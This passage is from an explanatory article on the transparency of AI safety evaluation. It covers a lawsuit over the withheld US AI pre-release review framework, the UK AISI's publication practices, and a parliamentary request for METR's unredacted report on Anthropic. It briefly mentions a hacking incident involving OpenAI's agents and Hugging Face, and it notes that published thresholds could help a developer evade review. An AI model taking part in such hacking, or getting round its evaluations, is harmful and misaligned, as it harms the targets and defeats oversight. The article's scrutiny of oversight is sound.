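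The complaint also includes a safety argument. Within about six weeks of the hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside evaluators published detailed accounts of what went wrong. People working to prevent a repeat could read these accounts but could not find out whether the government tests for the same kind of failure in its review.

The first records arrived in September. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the government had released 132 pages and redacted nearly everything of interest. He learned little beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussions.

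Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to produce key documents despite this agreement. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the October 30 refusal letter in detail. The government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page.

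| Withheld records | Pages | The government's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31, 2026 | 7 | National security; a law on sharing cybersecurity information; presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice |
| A draft executive order, dated May 24, 2026 | 7 | Presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | National security; the same cybersecurity law; confidential commercial information |

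The government has a reasonable case for withholding some of this information. The names of trusted partners came from companies' confidential customer lists, and thieves who wanted a powerful hacking model could use them to choose targets. Publishing the exact threshold for covered models might also help a developer keep a model just below the threshold. But Protect Democracy had said it was not asking for the classified tests or thresholds.

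Withholding the whole framework is harder to justify. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, and in August an official had described the framework as unclassified. The government may have classified it later, or may consider only parts of it classified. The exemption for internal deliberation mainly protects officials' advice before a decision, but the White House had called the framework complete and arranged a meeting with companies to review it.

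The government also claimed that it could not reasonably separate out any part of the 60 pages for release. That is a strong claim about a seven-page document that presumably includes ordinary administrative rules, such as how a company applies for a review. In the documents it examined, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

The lawsuit did produce one useful disclosure, a list of the withheld records with each one's date, length and grounds for secrecy. The government had to provide the list to defend its refusal. Critics can now dispute the grounds for withholding a particular document, which they could not do in August.

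### What the UK's AI Security Institute publishes

The UK's AISI publishes much more about its tests than the US government does, but it decides what to publish. In its February 2024 statement of its approach, AISI said it planned to keep details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. It also planned to publish selected results, leaving out information that was proprietary or sensitive to national security.

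In May 2024, AISI published its first set of results, from tests of five models. It reported that several had done about as well as people with doctoral-level training on more than 600 private questions about chemistry and biology. It identified the models by colour instead of name, so readers could not tell which companies had made them.

AISI has since published results for named models, including its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. It also gives away Inspect, the software it uses to build and run tests. Other researchers can therefore reproduce its general approach, although they can't check scores on questions that AISI keeps private.

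AISI is not a regulator, and it usually tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers. Like METR, it has to maintain relationships with the companies it evaluates. It is part of a government department, so people can request its records under the UK's Freedom of Information Act. But the Act has exemptions for national security and commercial interests, which probably cover the same kinds of detail that AISI leaves out of its reports.

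### Parliament's request for METR's report

On November 27, 2026, a UK parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic to ask for the unredacted version of METR's report on the company. Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence. The committee can use METR's public table of what it could and could not discuss as a guide to what is missing.

A committee with the full report could check whether each redacted passage could help rival developers, which is Anthropic's reason for the redactions. Members could ask the company why a particular estimate would help a competitor, and follow up if the answer was unconvincing. They could also show the evidence to technical advisers they chose, who might interpret it differently from METR.

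A parliamentary committee can ask all the developers the same questions in public and draw attention to any that refuse. METR can see developers' private records only with their agreement, and it has avoided inviting comparisons between companies. The committee can also ask ministers whether AISI has seen the evidence and reached the same conclusion, and examine the terms under which METR worked. Its members don't depend on an AI company inviting them back, and Parliament can change the law if voluntary disclosure proves inadequate.

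But the committee has limited power over Anthropic. UK select committees can order people to appear and hand over documents, but they have few practical ways to punish a refusal, especially by a company based abroad. The US Congress could enforce a demand against Anthropic more easily.

In 2018, a House of Commons committee used its powers to obtain internal Facebook documents from the founder of another software company while he was visiting London. It published many of them even though a California court had sealed them. Anthropic could reasonably worry that a committee would do the same with its research data.

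The committee could reduce that worry by letting a few members and advisers read the report in a secure room and agreeing in advance on what they could publish. The public would still have to trust people who had seen secret evidence, but those people would include politicians from rival parties, whom Anthropic had not chosen, and they could say publicly whether that evidence supports METR's conclusions.
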